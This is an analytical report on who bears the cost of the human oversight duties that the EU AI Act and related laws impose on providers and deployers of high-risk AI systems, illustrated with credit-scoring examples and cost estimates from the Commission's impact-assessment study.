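# Who Bears the Cost of Mandated Human Oversight in AI Deployments

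## What human oversight rules require, and of whom

In AI law, human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires them for systems it classes as high-risk, and several other laws impose narrower duties of the same kind. Compliance involves designing the controls, training staff and paying for their hours. Who ends up bearing that expense is disputed, and any answer has to start from what the law requires of each party.

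When a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and uses it on applications for consumer loans, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider, roughly, as a firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, uses the Act's wording to define a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

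The company must design the system so that a loan officer can supervise it. It must also run a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products). Before the first sale, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. For credit scoring, the company does this check itself. The bank must find the loan officer, train them and give them the power to overrule the score. It must also follow the company's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

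A deployer can also be a provider. A bank that has a scoring system built for its own use, under its own name, is both. A bank that puts its brand on a bought system, or substantially modifies it, also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and open the system for testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the vendor's duty to help more specific.

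Often a credit bureau runs the scoring system and sells lenders only the score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the bureau in this arrangement as the deployer, even though a lender makes the loan decision. Under this reading, the bureau has to supply the overseers, and a lender that only acts on the score may have no duty under Article 26.

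### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, in text consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives the aim as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

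The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the bank's case the loan officer must be able to:

- understand what the scoring system can and cannot do, and watch it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret a score correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its result;
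- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. A tool that refuses loans on its own would presumably need more oversight than one whose score an officer reads alongside the applicant's file. The article sets no staffing ratio, minimum share of decisions to check or time limit for a response.

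The third paragraph of Article 14 matters most for who pays. Under it, the provider may build oversight measures into the product, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor of the scoring system could program it to hold back borderline cases and show the officer which factors drove each score. Or it could ship a plainer product with an instruction that the bank re-examine a sample of refusals every week. Either might satisfy the article. The vendor's choice determines whether the expense falls on its own development budget or on the bank's payroll. The measures must match the risk, which sets a minimum, and a large bank can bargain over anything beyond that. A small lender buying a standard product will probably accept the instructions as written.

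Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a camera feed against a database). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

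Outside that exception, Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as a standard of capability, under which a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can hardly verify that ability but can observe procedure, such as whether the bank assigned someone and whether that person attended a course. As evidence that procedure is a poor proxy, Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The share could be quite different in lending. Still, a bank can document a training course far more cheaply than it can keep an officer alert through a long run of correct scores, so the cost of complying on paper may be a poor guide to the cost of oversight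 that works.

### Whom the deployer must assign

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank officer who needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal arguably lacks that authority, so the bank may have to use more senior and better-paid people than it otherwise would.

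The bank may organise its own resources as it chooses to carry out the measures the vendor has indicated, for example by putting oversight in a central team or spreading it across branches. It must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

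A financial institution that already complies with EU rules on its internal governance counts as having met the monitoring duty. This applies only to monitoring, so the institution still has to assign its overseers. Most other deployers can't meet the monitoring duty this way, and an employer that uses software to sort job applications may have no compliance department comparable to a bank's.

The 2026 amendments softened a separate duty in Article 4 on the general AI literacy of staff. Firms must now support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the more specific competence and training requirement in Article 26 remains. Articles 14 and 26 set no lower standard for small firms; the relief for SMEs and small mid-caps is in other parts of the Act.

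Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day, it could let the system decide all of them while an officer monitors the refusal rates, examines a sample and is ready to switch the system off. The Act does not rule this out, though whether it is enough depends on the vendor's instructions and the risk. Human review, meaning a person's examination of an individual output, is one form of oversight. The Act requires it for remote biometric identification, and also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

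### The right to human intervention under the GDPR

The bank is also subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on automated decisions intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

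The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The resulting workload differs from the one under the AI Act. Suppose the bank automatically refuses 300 of its 1,000 daily applicants and 2% of those refused ask for human review, so an officer reconsiders six files a day. The bank could avoid Article 22 by having officers make every decision, with the score as one input, but it would then have to pay for 1,000 examinations a day. Having officers merely sign off the system's output would not exempt the bank, because European data-protection authorities expect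 a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore bind the bureau, which the Commission's draft guidelines also treat as the deployer. The wording may still change, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to redraft Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital rules. That package was still going through the legislature when the law firm DLA Piper published its briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in July 2026.

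Comparable duties exist outside the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI. California's privacy agency completed regulations in September 2025 that give businesses until 1 January 2027 to offer consumers an opt-out from significant automated decisions or, in many cases, an appeal to a human reviewer. Colorado's 2024 AI statute provided for appeals with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so the original text is not a reliable guide to current duties there.

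### Which systems count as high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. One is through Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area qualify. The systems covered by Annex III are the stand-alone ones, including the bank's scoring system.

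The other route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. DLA Piper classes AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown as a safety component, but not AI that optimises a plant's energy consumption, whose failure would only waste energy. Machinery also fell under this route until the 2026 amendments moved it to a regime under its own safety regulation.

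Small differences in a system's purpose can determine whether a lender has these duties at all. The Commission's draft guidelines cover systems that assess individuals for consumer credit or mortgages, but not those that assess only companies. They cover a system that sets loan prices only if it also assesses creditworthiness. They exclude fraud detection, and they also exclude scoring solely for premium credit cards or travel loans, which the Commission does not regard as essential services. The provider must show that its system serves only such non-essential purposes.

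Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or do only preparatory work for an assessment. This exemption is unlikely to help the bank, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes evaluating someone's economic situation and reliability.

The Commission's position is that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The human role may, however, help to show that the system's task is only preparatory. Bauer describes a narrower rule, under which adding a person fails to change the classification only if that person cannot overturn the output. If the Commission's reading holds, firms cannot avoid the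 other high-risk duties by adding a reviewer, and the cost of oversight is added to the cost of those duties. The guidelines are a draft, however, and the companion volume, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

### When the duties begin

No firm is subject to the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers said they postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were late, and cited the risk of a significant increase in implementation costs. Every figure for what the duties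 cost is therefore a forecast or an analogy from another law.

Providers still lack a harmonised standard for designing human oversight into their systems. A harmonised standard is a technical specification with official EU recognition, and systems that comply with one are presumed to meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, one standard had been published by then, covering quality management systems. The others, including human oversight, were still in preparation.

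If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers can sell further units of the same type and model without new obligations. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 without the Act's oversight duties, while a competitor that buys a new product in 2028 needs trained overseers from the first day. How long this advantage lasts will depend on whether retraining a scoring model on fresh data counts as a significant change.

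### Fixed costs, volume costs and incidence

The duties create fixed costs and volume costs. Fixed costs, such as designing the override screen, writing the oversight procedure and preparing the first training course, do not depend on how many customers a firm has or how many decisions it makes. Volume costs rise with the number of decisions that people review, and consist mostly of reviewers' time. Some costs fall between the two. For example, even the smallest lender needs one trained overseer, but it needs a second only when there is too much work for one person.

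The average cost of oversight per decision is F/N + s × c, where F is the yearly fixed cost, N the number of decisions a year, s the share of decisions that staff review and c the cost of one review. In a hypothetical example, two lenders each have fixed costs of €100,000 a year, and each review takes ten minutes of an officer's time at €30 an hour, so it costs €5. One lender makes 2,000 decisions a year and the other 200,000.

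| | Small lender (2,000 decisions) | Large lender (200,000 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per decision | €50.00 | €0.50 |
| Total per decision, every decision reviewed | €55.00 | €5.50 |
| Total per decision, one in ten reviewed | €50.50 | €1.00 |

Reviewing one in ten decisions instead of all of them cuts the large lender's oversight costs by 82% and the small lender's by 8%. On these figures, a law that allows sampling would help the large lender far more than the small one. This difference would shrink if the small lender could buy most of its fixed-cost items ready-made from a vendor that spreads their cost over hundreds of customers.

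The sums also don't show who is worse off in the end. Economists distinguish the legal duty to pay a cost from its incidence, which means who bears the cost after prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. With value-added tax, for example, shops send the money to the state, but customers pay much of it through higher prices. Article 26 obliges the bank to provide the loan officer. The bank may recover the officer's salary from borrowers through higher interest rates, take it out of profits, or give the officer more files per hour. It may also stop making small loans if a €5 review would use up the margin, in which case applicants who never appear in the bank's accounts bear part of the cost.

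## Four answers to the question of who pays

People who argue about the AI Act give four main answers: small firms pay, hardly anyone pays much, the organisations that use AI pay, or the people affected by the AI's decisions pay. These answers can overlap, since a cost may fall on a small firm first and on its customers later. Most advocates of these answers discuss the high-risk duties as a package that includes human oversight, quality management, documentation and conformity assessment. An argument that holds for the package may be weaker for oversight alone.

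### Small firms

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation argued in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that complying for one high-risk product could take a large part of a small company's yearly profit. Other researchers dispute the estimate. Mueller predicted that small companies would then invest less in AI or set up elsewhere, and that foreign competitors would take their customers. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry American think tank, and Haataja and Bryson call the Center a lobbyist in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* ITIF's summary of the Center's report lists human oversight "at all times" among the burdens, but the final Act's oversight requirement is looser.

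The reasoning is that a small provider has fewer sales over which to spread fixed costs, such as the cost of a quality management system. The German AI Association (2026), which represents more than 580 start-ups and other small and medium-sized businesses, adds that small firms are short of people as well as money. It cites a legal-technology company that faces about a thousand pages of relevant regulatory material, more than a small organisation can study systematically. A mid-sized maker of industrial AI reported spending "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without adding any real value to its product. The association argues that this money should go into product development and safety testing.

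Uncertainty about technical standards makes the problem worse. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025), secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, counted 45 standards as necessary. European standards bodies had published 15 of them by then, and none had official EU recognition. A small firm could guess what compliance meant and risk doing the work twice, or it could hold back its product. Toffaletti argued that the large providers of foundation models, which have their own compliance teams, could handle such burdens.

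Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, responded that a later deadline does not reduce the cost of complying. This slightly overstates the point, because the delay leaves time for standards and templates that could save firms some of the work. ACT itself complains that it asked for more practical tools of this kind and got too few.

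These associations all represent companies that would have to pay, so they have reason to stress the expense. But the German AI Association opposed removing substantive obligations without a demonstrated justification, and wanted to keep the requirement that some deployers assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

Industry bodies also disagree about which rules are cheapest for small firms. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for AI in machinery, medical devices and radio equipment to be moved to a part of the Act that leaves more to each sector's own safety law. On the same day, 13 March 2026, the German AI Association gave the opposite advice. It argued that common AI rules let a provider use one quality management system across several product lines, whereas separate approval in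 each sector would cost small firms more. Lawmakers moved machinery but not medical devices.

### When a large firm gains from a costly rule

Besides absorbing the duties, large firms might benefit from them, a concern based on forty-year-old economic theory. In October 2023, a leaked US State Department analysis warned that the EU AI Act could favour entrenched companies over smaller entrants, according to Akin's *EU AI Act Could Limit Competition* (2023).

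*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant firm to weaken its competitors. It can cut prices until they leave, but it loses money immediately and may never earn it back. Or it can raise their production costs. Rivals with higher costs reduce their output, so the dominant firm can raise its price or its market share at once, even if no rival leaves. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

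Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when firms would want a regulation for this reason. A group of firms gains if the market price rises by more than the group's own average cost. In the simplest version of their model, no firm can set the price alone and all firms respond equally strongly to price changes. The price rise is then

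Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e_D / e_S)

Here ΔMC is the increase in marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), averaged across firms and weighted by market share. The elasticity e_D measures how sharply buyers cut purchases when the price rises, and e_S measures how sharply sellers expand output.

Suppose large vendors handle 60% of credit scoring and small vendors 40%. A new rule adds €1 to the large vendors' cost per score and €5 to the small vendors', so ΔMC is 0.6 × €1 + 0.4 × €5 = €2.60. If e_D is 0.5 and e_S is 1, the price rises by about €1.73. If output doesn't change, the large vendors earn 73 cents more per score and the small ones lose €3.27. But if lenders can easily do without the product and e_D is 3, the price rises by only 65 cents, so the large vendors lose as well and have no reason to want the rule.

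The theory fits small AI firms' complaints less well than it first seems to. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature is about variable costs, which rise with output. A quality management system or an override screen is mainly a fixed cost. It does not make the next score more expensive to produce, so in this model the price does not change and the large vendor just has an added expense. The large vendor gains only if that expense drives small vendors out or discourages new ones from entering, which Salop and Scheffman's framework allows for. Reviewers' time does raise marginal cost, but mostly for the deployer, and large and small banks may pay about the same for ten minutes of it.

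Salop and colleagues acknowledged that there was little decisive evidence that firms seek regulation for this purpose. They added that a rule can enrich some producers and still benefit consumers, so a gain to large firms would not show that the rule was bad. Large companies are also among those complaining about the AI Act, and one of Bonefeld-Dahl's examples is among Europe's largest automotive companies. Large labs may gain where car makers would not, but there is little evidence so far that large firms in general welcome these duties.

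### A modest cost that fades

CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and two consultancies prepared the cost study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Mueller's estimates drew on that study, so CEPS was defending its own work when it objected to them in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

CEPS had two main objections. The first was that Mueller seemed to have applied the estimated cost of compliance to all investment in AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. CEPS added that Mueller had treated whole sectors, such as education and finance, as high-risk, instead of particular uses within them. In education, the proposal covered systems that assess students or determine who is admitted, so the duties would not apply to a system that draws up timetables. The second objection was that companies already do part of what the Act requires. A vendor of credit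 scores has to check whether they predict defaults or nobody will buy them, and only work beyond this is a cost of the law. Setting up a quality management system is expensive, but a firm does it once, pays less to maintain it and can use it for later products.

The Commission, which proposed the Act, took a similar view of small firms. The Irish government's *AI Act - SME Test* (2025) reports that the Commission's impact assessment concluded that most SMEs would be unaffected, because the obligations applied only to high-risk uses. SMEs outside the scope would even benefit from knowing they could use AI without compliance costs.

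These are good arguments about the average firm, but the first answer is about a less typical one. A start-up whose only product ranks job applicants has a high-risk system, however rare such systems are in the economy. It may also have few existing procedures to build on. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality management systems out of their estimate because most companies making AI already had them, and said counting them would be "misleading". Mueller counted them. The two sides could each be right about different firms, since an established maker of medical devices almost certainly has such a system and a new software company may well not. CEPS itself conceded that the costs were significant, especially for SMEs.

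A more ambitious version of this answer treats compliance as something small firms can sell. In *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe's New Ambitious AI Regulation*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters (2025) argues that the Act makes firms analyse their training data for biases, which leads to more accurate systems and eventually to a better reputation. Küsters and Waber (2025) brought the argument to the *Harvard Business Review* in *How SMEs Can Prepare for the EU's AI Regulations*, presenting complex regulation as an opportunity for smaller businesses to "win on compliance".

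This could happen because a bank can't easily tell whether an unknown vendor's scoring system is any good, so it may prefer a famous brand. Legally required documents that authorities can check would give the unknown vendor a way to prove its quality. But every competitor must produce the same documents, so a small firm wins only if it complies earlier or better than others, or if the buyer would otherwise not have considered small firms at all. Küsters's example is also about data. A stop button does not make a model more accurate, although the vendor might learn where the model goes wrong from a record of the cases in which loan officers overrode the score.

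Some companies do seem to value the rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), reports broadly positive views of the Act from interviews with companies, which said that a common European framework creates a level playing field and strengthens public trust. The German AI Association took its examples of the thousand pages and the costly consultants from a study by the same three researchers, so companies can evidently approve of the Act and still find it expensive.

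Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, support the trust argument with the history of aviation. Two of them work for Adevinta, an online classifieds group, and the others for a university and a research centre. They write that an airline passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit much of the improvement to safety regulation and argue that it gave the public confidence to fly. Better engines and navigation must have contributed too. A safer industry is good for aviation as a whole, but that is little evidence of how its smallest manufacturers fared.

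### The organisations that use AI

The third answer is that deployers pay more than developers, because a vendor designs an override screen once, but someone has to sit in front of it every working day. This answer is more an inference from Articles 14 and 26 than the position of any particular lobby. Haataja and Bryson's cost analysis does cover deployers as well as providers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the full study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, has a chapter on deployers' duties. Its publisher, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, wants simplification to mean clearer responsibilities instead of deregulation.

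Suppose a vendor spends €300,000 on the override screen, instructions and training material, and sells its system to 100 lenders. Each lender then assigns half of one officer's working time to oversight, at €25,000 a year. The vendor has spent €3,000 per customer once, while the lenders together spend €2.5 million every year. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how many customers the vendor has. With only five, it would have spent €60,000 on each, which is more than a lender spends on oversight in two years.

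The provider has some expenses that the deployer does not. CEPS noted that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. A small bank that buys its scoring software and leaves it unchanged would not have to set one up under the Act, although Mueller had written of the cost to a small business that "deploys" a high-risk system. For a new vendor with few customers, the cost of a quality management system could easily exceed everything its customers spend on staff in the first years.

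Contracts can move costs in either direction. The German AI Association complains that larger deployers are free to reassign their obligations to smaller providers, regardless of who controls the system. A hospital group might, for example, require a ten-person software firm to monitor its product's performance on every ward and to cover losses from errors that nobody noticed. The association argues that a provider can't reasonably take on duties that require control over how customers use its system, and it supported amendments in the European Parliament to limit the practice. A small lender, by contrast, has little choice but to accept a large vendor's standard instructions. Bargaining power may therefore matter more than whether a firm develops AI or uses it, which would make the third answer similar to the first.

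It is also unclear how much of the deployer's payroll to count. Suppose a bank with ten loan officers introduces a scoring system and keeps two of them as overseers. It spends less on staff than before, but more than it would with no overseers. The law adds two salaries to the bank's wage bill if it would otherwise have dismissed both officers, but nothing if it would have kept them anyway to catch expensive mistakes. CEPS's argument about ordinary practice applies to deployers as much as to software companies.

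Some deployers may become providers without intending to. Staff at the automotive company in Bonefeld-Dahl's example use an internal AI platform to build about 300 small applications a week, and Bonefeld-Dahl fears that each could need its own documentation. The German AI Association has a related concern about companies that share AI systems among their subsidiaries. Human oversight duties would apply only to applications with a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job candidates. For those, the company might have to both design and staff the controls.

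### The people subject to the decisions

The costs discussed so far all appear in some organisation's accounts. But if nobody checks a faulty credit score, the bank saves an officer's wages, while the applicant it wrongly refuses borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without a loan. Economists call the applicant's loss an external cost because it falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. On the fourth view, oversight duties move part of this existing cost from the applicant to the bank. The same reasoning applies to an employee dismissed because of a faulty rating or a patient injured because of a misread scan.

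In a position paper calling for regulation, Eguiluz and colleagues argue that people can't effectively challenge AI-based decisions or obtain redress when those decisions lack regulatory oversight. Their examples include opaque credit scores that disadvantage low-income applicants and automated assessments of welfare eligibility. They also cite SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020, a court found that SyRI violated human rights, partly because it was not transparent.

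Such losses are much harder to add up than compliance costs. A trade association can ask its members what they spend on lawyers, but wrongly refused applicants often don't know that there was an error, and they have no association to collect their reports.

The argument depends on how many mistakes officers catch. Suppose the bank automatically refuses 300 of its 1,000 applicants a day, three of those refusals are mistakes, and each mistake costs the applicant €1,000. The applicants lose €3,000 a day. If an officer reviews all 300 refusals at €5 each, the bank spends €1,500 a day. Counting everyone's money equally, the review is worth its cost only if officers catch more than half of the mistakes. If they catch one in three, the bank spends €1,500 to save applicants €1,000.

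Eguiluz and colleagues warn that human overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they make decisions look legitimate while nobody really examines them. In the example, the bank would still pay €1,500 a day and the applicants would still lose €3,000, with less chance that anyone would listen to their complaints. The fourth answer is therefore an argument for oversight that works, but only a weak one for a duty that firms can satisfy with a training certificate.

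Bonefeld-Dahl denies that there is a hidden cost to shift in sectors such as machinery and medical devices. These sectors already have strict safety rules, and Bonefeld-Dahl sees no evidence of harm from AI that would justify tight oversight. The objection is serious where harm is visible. Machine injuries are usually recorded, so a lack of reported accidents is some evidence of safety. A lack of reported wrongful refusals in credit or hiring is much weaker evidence, and Bonefeld-Dahl does not extend the argument to those areas.

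One of Bonefeld-Dahl's cases shows how hard the comparison can be, even in a factory. Animals kept triggering a manufacturer's safety light barriers at night and shutting down production. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The requirements Bonefeld-Dahl lists include technical documentation, penetration testing and monitoring after sale, but not human oversight. The manufacturer still has its false alarms, which are a real cost of regulation. But if the camera had failed to recognise a worker, the harm would have fallen on the worker, and Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't say how likely such a failure was.

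### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Mueller's argument holds only if a small provider starts with almost none of the necessary procedures, whereas CEPS assumes that it already has many of them. The important questions are therefore how much set-up work the Act adds for a small provider and whether the provider can buy some of it ready-made.

Reviewers' time matters mainly for the third and fourth answers. Deployers bear the larger share of the cost if staff must examine many decisions and spend more than a moment on each. If a monthly sample is enough, the vendor's development costs may be larger. How many errors reviewers catch determines whether people affected by the decisions get anything in return.

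None of this settles who ultimately bears the cost. A vendor whose product has no close substitute can pass its costs on to the banks that buy it, but a small lender whose competitors have lower costs per loan probably can't pass its own on to borrowers.

Two earlier EU regimes, for data protection and for medical devices, also imposed fixed costs on small and large firms. Evidence from these regimes can show whether small firms left the market or launched fewer products, and whether large firms gained customers as a result. The theory of raising rivals' costs applies to a mostly fixed cost only if both happen.

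Relief for small firms rests on the uncertain assumption that they bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the share of wages going to compliance work peaks in establishments of around 500 employees. A firm of that size is too big to be an SME under EU law, though it can qualify as a small mid-cap.

Duties could instead depend on how much damage a system can do. A bank might then examine a small sample of low-stakes decisions and every refusal that could deprive someone of a home. This would help both small firms and applicants, provided someone can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous. Otherwise the bank saves money on review while refused applicants bear the harm of more uncorrected mistakes.

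## What it costs to set up oversight

Most of the figures quoted for the cost of the AI Act go back to the cost study behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) priced each requirement separately and estimated human oversight at €7,764 per system. It used five requirements from a 2020 Commission white paper because there was no final legal text. Its figures are forecasts based on expert judgement.

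### How the study prices a requirement

The method is the Standard Cost Model, which many European governments use to estimate the burden of new rules. Analysts split a legal duty into activities, such as checking data or holding a meeting, and give each activity a time. The German government's version, which the study follows, comes with standard times for easy, moderate and complex tasks. The cost of a requirement is then

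hours of work × €32 + purchases + extra staff

The €32 is Eurostat's average hourly wage for the information and communication sector. Meeting the training data requirement, for example, takes about 86 hours and so costs €2,763.

Industry experts at the study's workshops objected that €32 was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues kept it as an EU average, reasoning that the objectors worked in the richer economies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, gives an average labour cost of €37.19 an hour for the same sector in 2020 and uses €40 in its own calculations.

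All the costs are for a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000, or one "AI unit". A system worth €340,000 counts as two units and costs twice as much to bring into compliance. Sales of the same product to three customers at €50,000 each count as slightly less than one unit. Compliance costs therefore rise in proportion to spending on AI, which makes an EU-wide total easier to estimate. However, the per-system figures can't be used to compare costs for small and large firms. The study covers firm size separately, in its section on quality management systems.

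Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which depend heavily on a company's size and in-house expertise. A start-up association told them that small firms need outside lawyers more often, so the omission probably understates small firms' costs most.

### Twenty-seven hours and a tenth of a data scientist

| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
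|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Human oversight makes up about 27% of the total. It includes 27 hours of work, ten for hiring, nine for software upgrades and eight for training. The rest is €500 for additional software and €6,400 a year for an experienced data scientist, who is assumed to spend a tenth of their time on oversight. The data scientist's time accounts for 82% of the oversight estimate, which would rise to €14,164 if they spent a fifth of their time on it.

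Renda and colleagues wrote that the human oversight requirement was "not easily applied to standardised tables". They didn't know how many existing systems lacked sufficient oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept for each use, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. The white paper's examples ranged from a person validating every refusal of social security benefits to a stop button in a driverless car, so a single average would be a poor guide to the cost of either.

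Some of the entries look small next to what Article 14 eventually required. The study describes the training as extensive but allots it eight hours, or €256. At the same wage, sending 20 loan officers on a one-day course would cost a lender €5,120. Nine hours of software work might be enough to connect an existing monitoring tool, but hardly enough to design and test a screen that shows an officer what drove a score and lets the officer overrule it.

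The study also does not distinguish developers from deployers, so it is unclear who would employ the data scientist. If three lenders each bought the same scoring system for €50,000, they would together account for 0.88 of an AI unit. Under the study's assumptions, they would share 0.088 of a data scientist, or roughly an hour a week each. That might cover someone looking at error rates, but it would not cover a loan officer examining applications, a cost that rises with the number of applications. The €7,764 is best read as a rough allowance for technical set-up and monitoring.

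Part of the oversight cost recurs. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but their EU-wide projection multiplies it only by each year's new investment, so a system bought in 2021 adds nothing to the projected cost for 2022. If a company needs the software and the 27 hours once but the data scientist every year, oversight costs €33,364 over five years. If labor costs €40 an hour instead of €32, the first-year figure rises from €7,764 to €9,580. Neither calculation is in the study, but both use its assumptions.

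The study also applied a discount for work that firms would do without a law. It had no data on how firms oversaw their systems, so it ranked sectors by how intensively they used data. It assumed that the best-prepared sector would save half its compliance costs and that the others would largely catch up by 2025. The discount for finance starts at about 8% in 2020 and reaches 50% five years later. Across all sectors it reaches 36%, which lowers the cost of the five requirements to €18,629 per system. Oversight would cost about €4,900 if the same discount applied to it. But the discount is weak evidence of how much oversight already exists, because a bank can use a lot of data without letting its loan officers overrule a score.

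### The quality management system

A provider must also have a quality management system, and for a firm that starts without one, this costs far more than the oversight measures. The system covers everything from data handling to monitoring after sale, so only part of its cost is for human oversight. But the provider can't avoid the cost of the system by building simpler oversight tools.

The estimate comes mainly from Renda and colleagues' interview with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. They then showed the figures to workshop participants, and six of the eleven who answered a short survey considered them the most realistic estimates. The two column headings in the study's table are swapped, so the version below follows the study's text.

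| Cost for a firm with 100 employees and one product | No quality management system yet | System already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff to use it | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 | €32,550 |
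| Documenting the system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **One-off total** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
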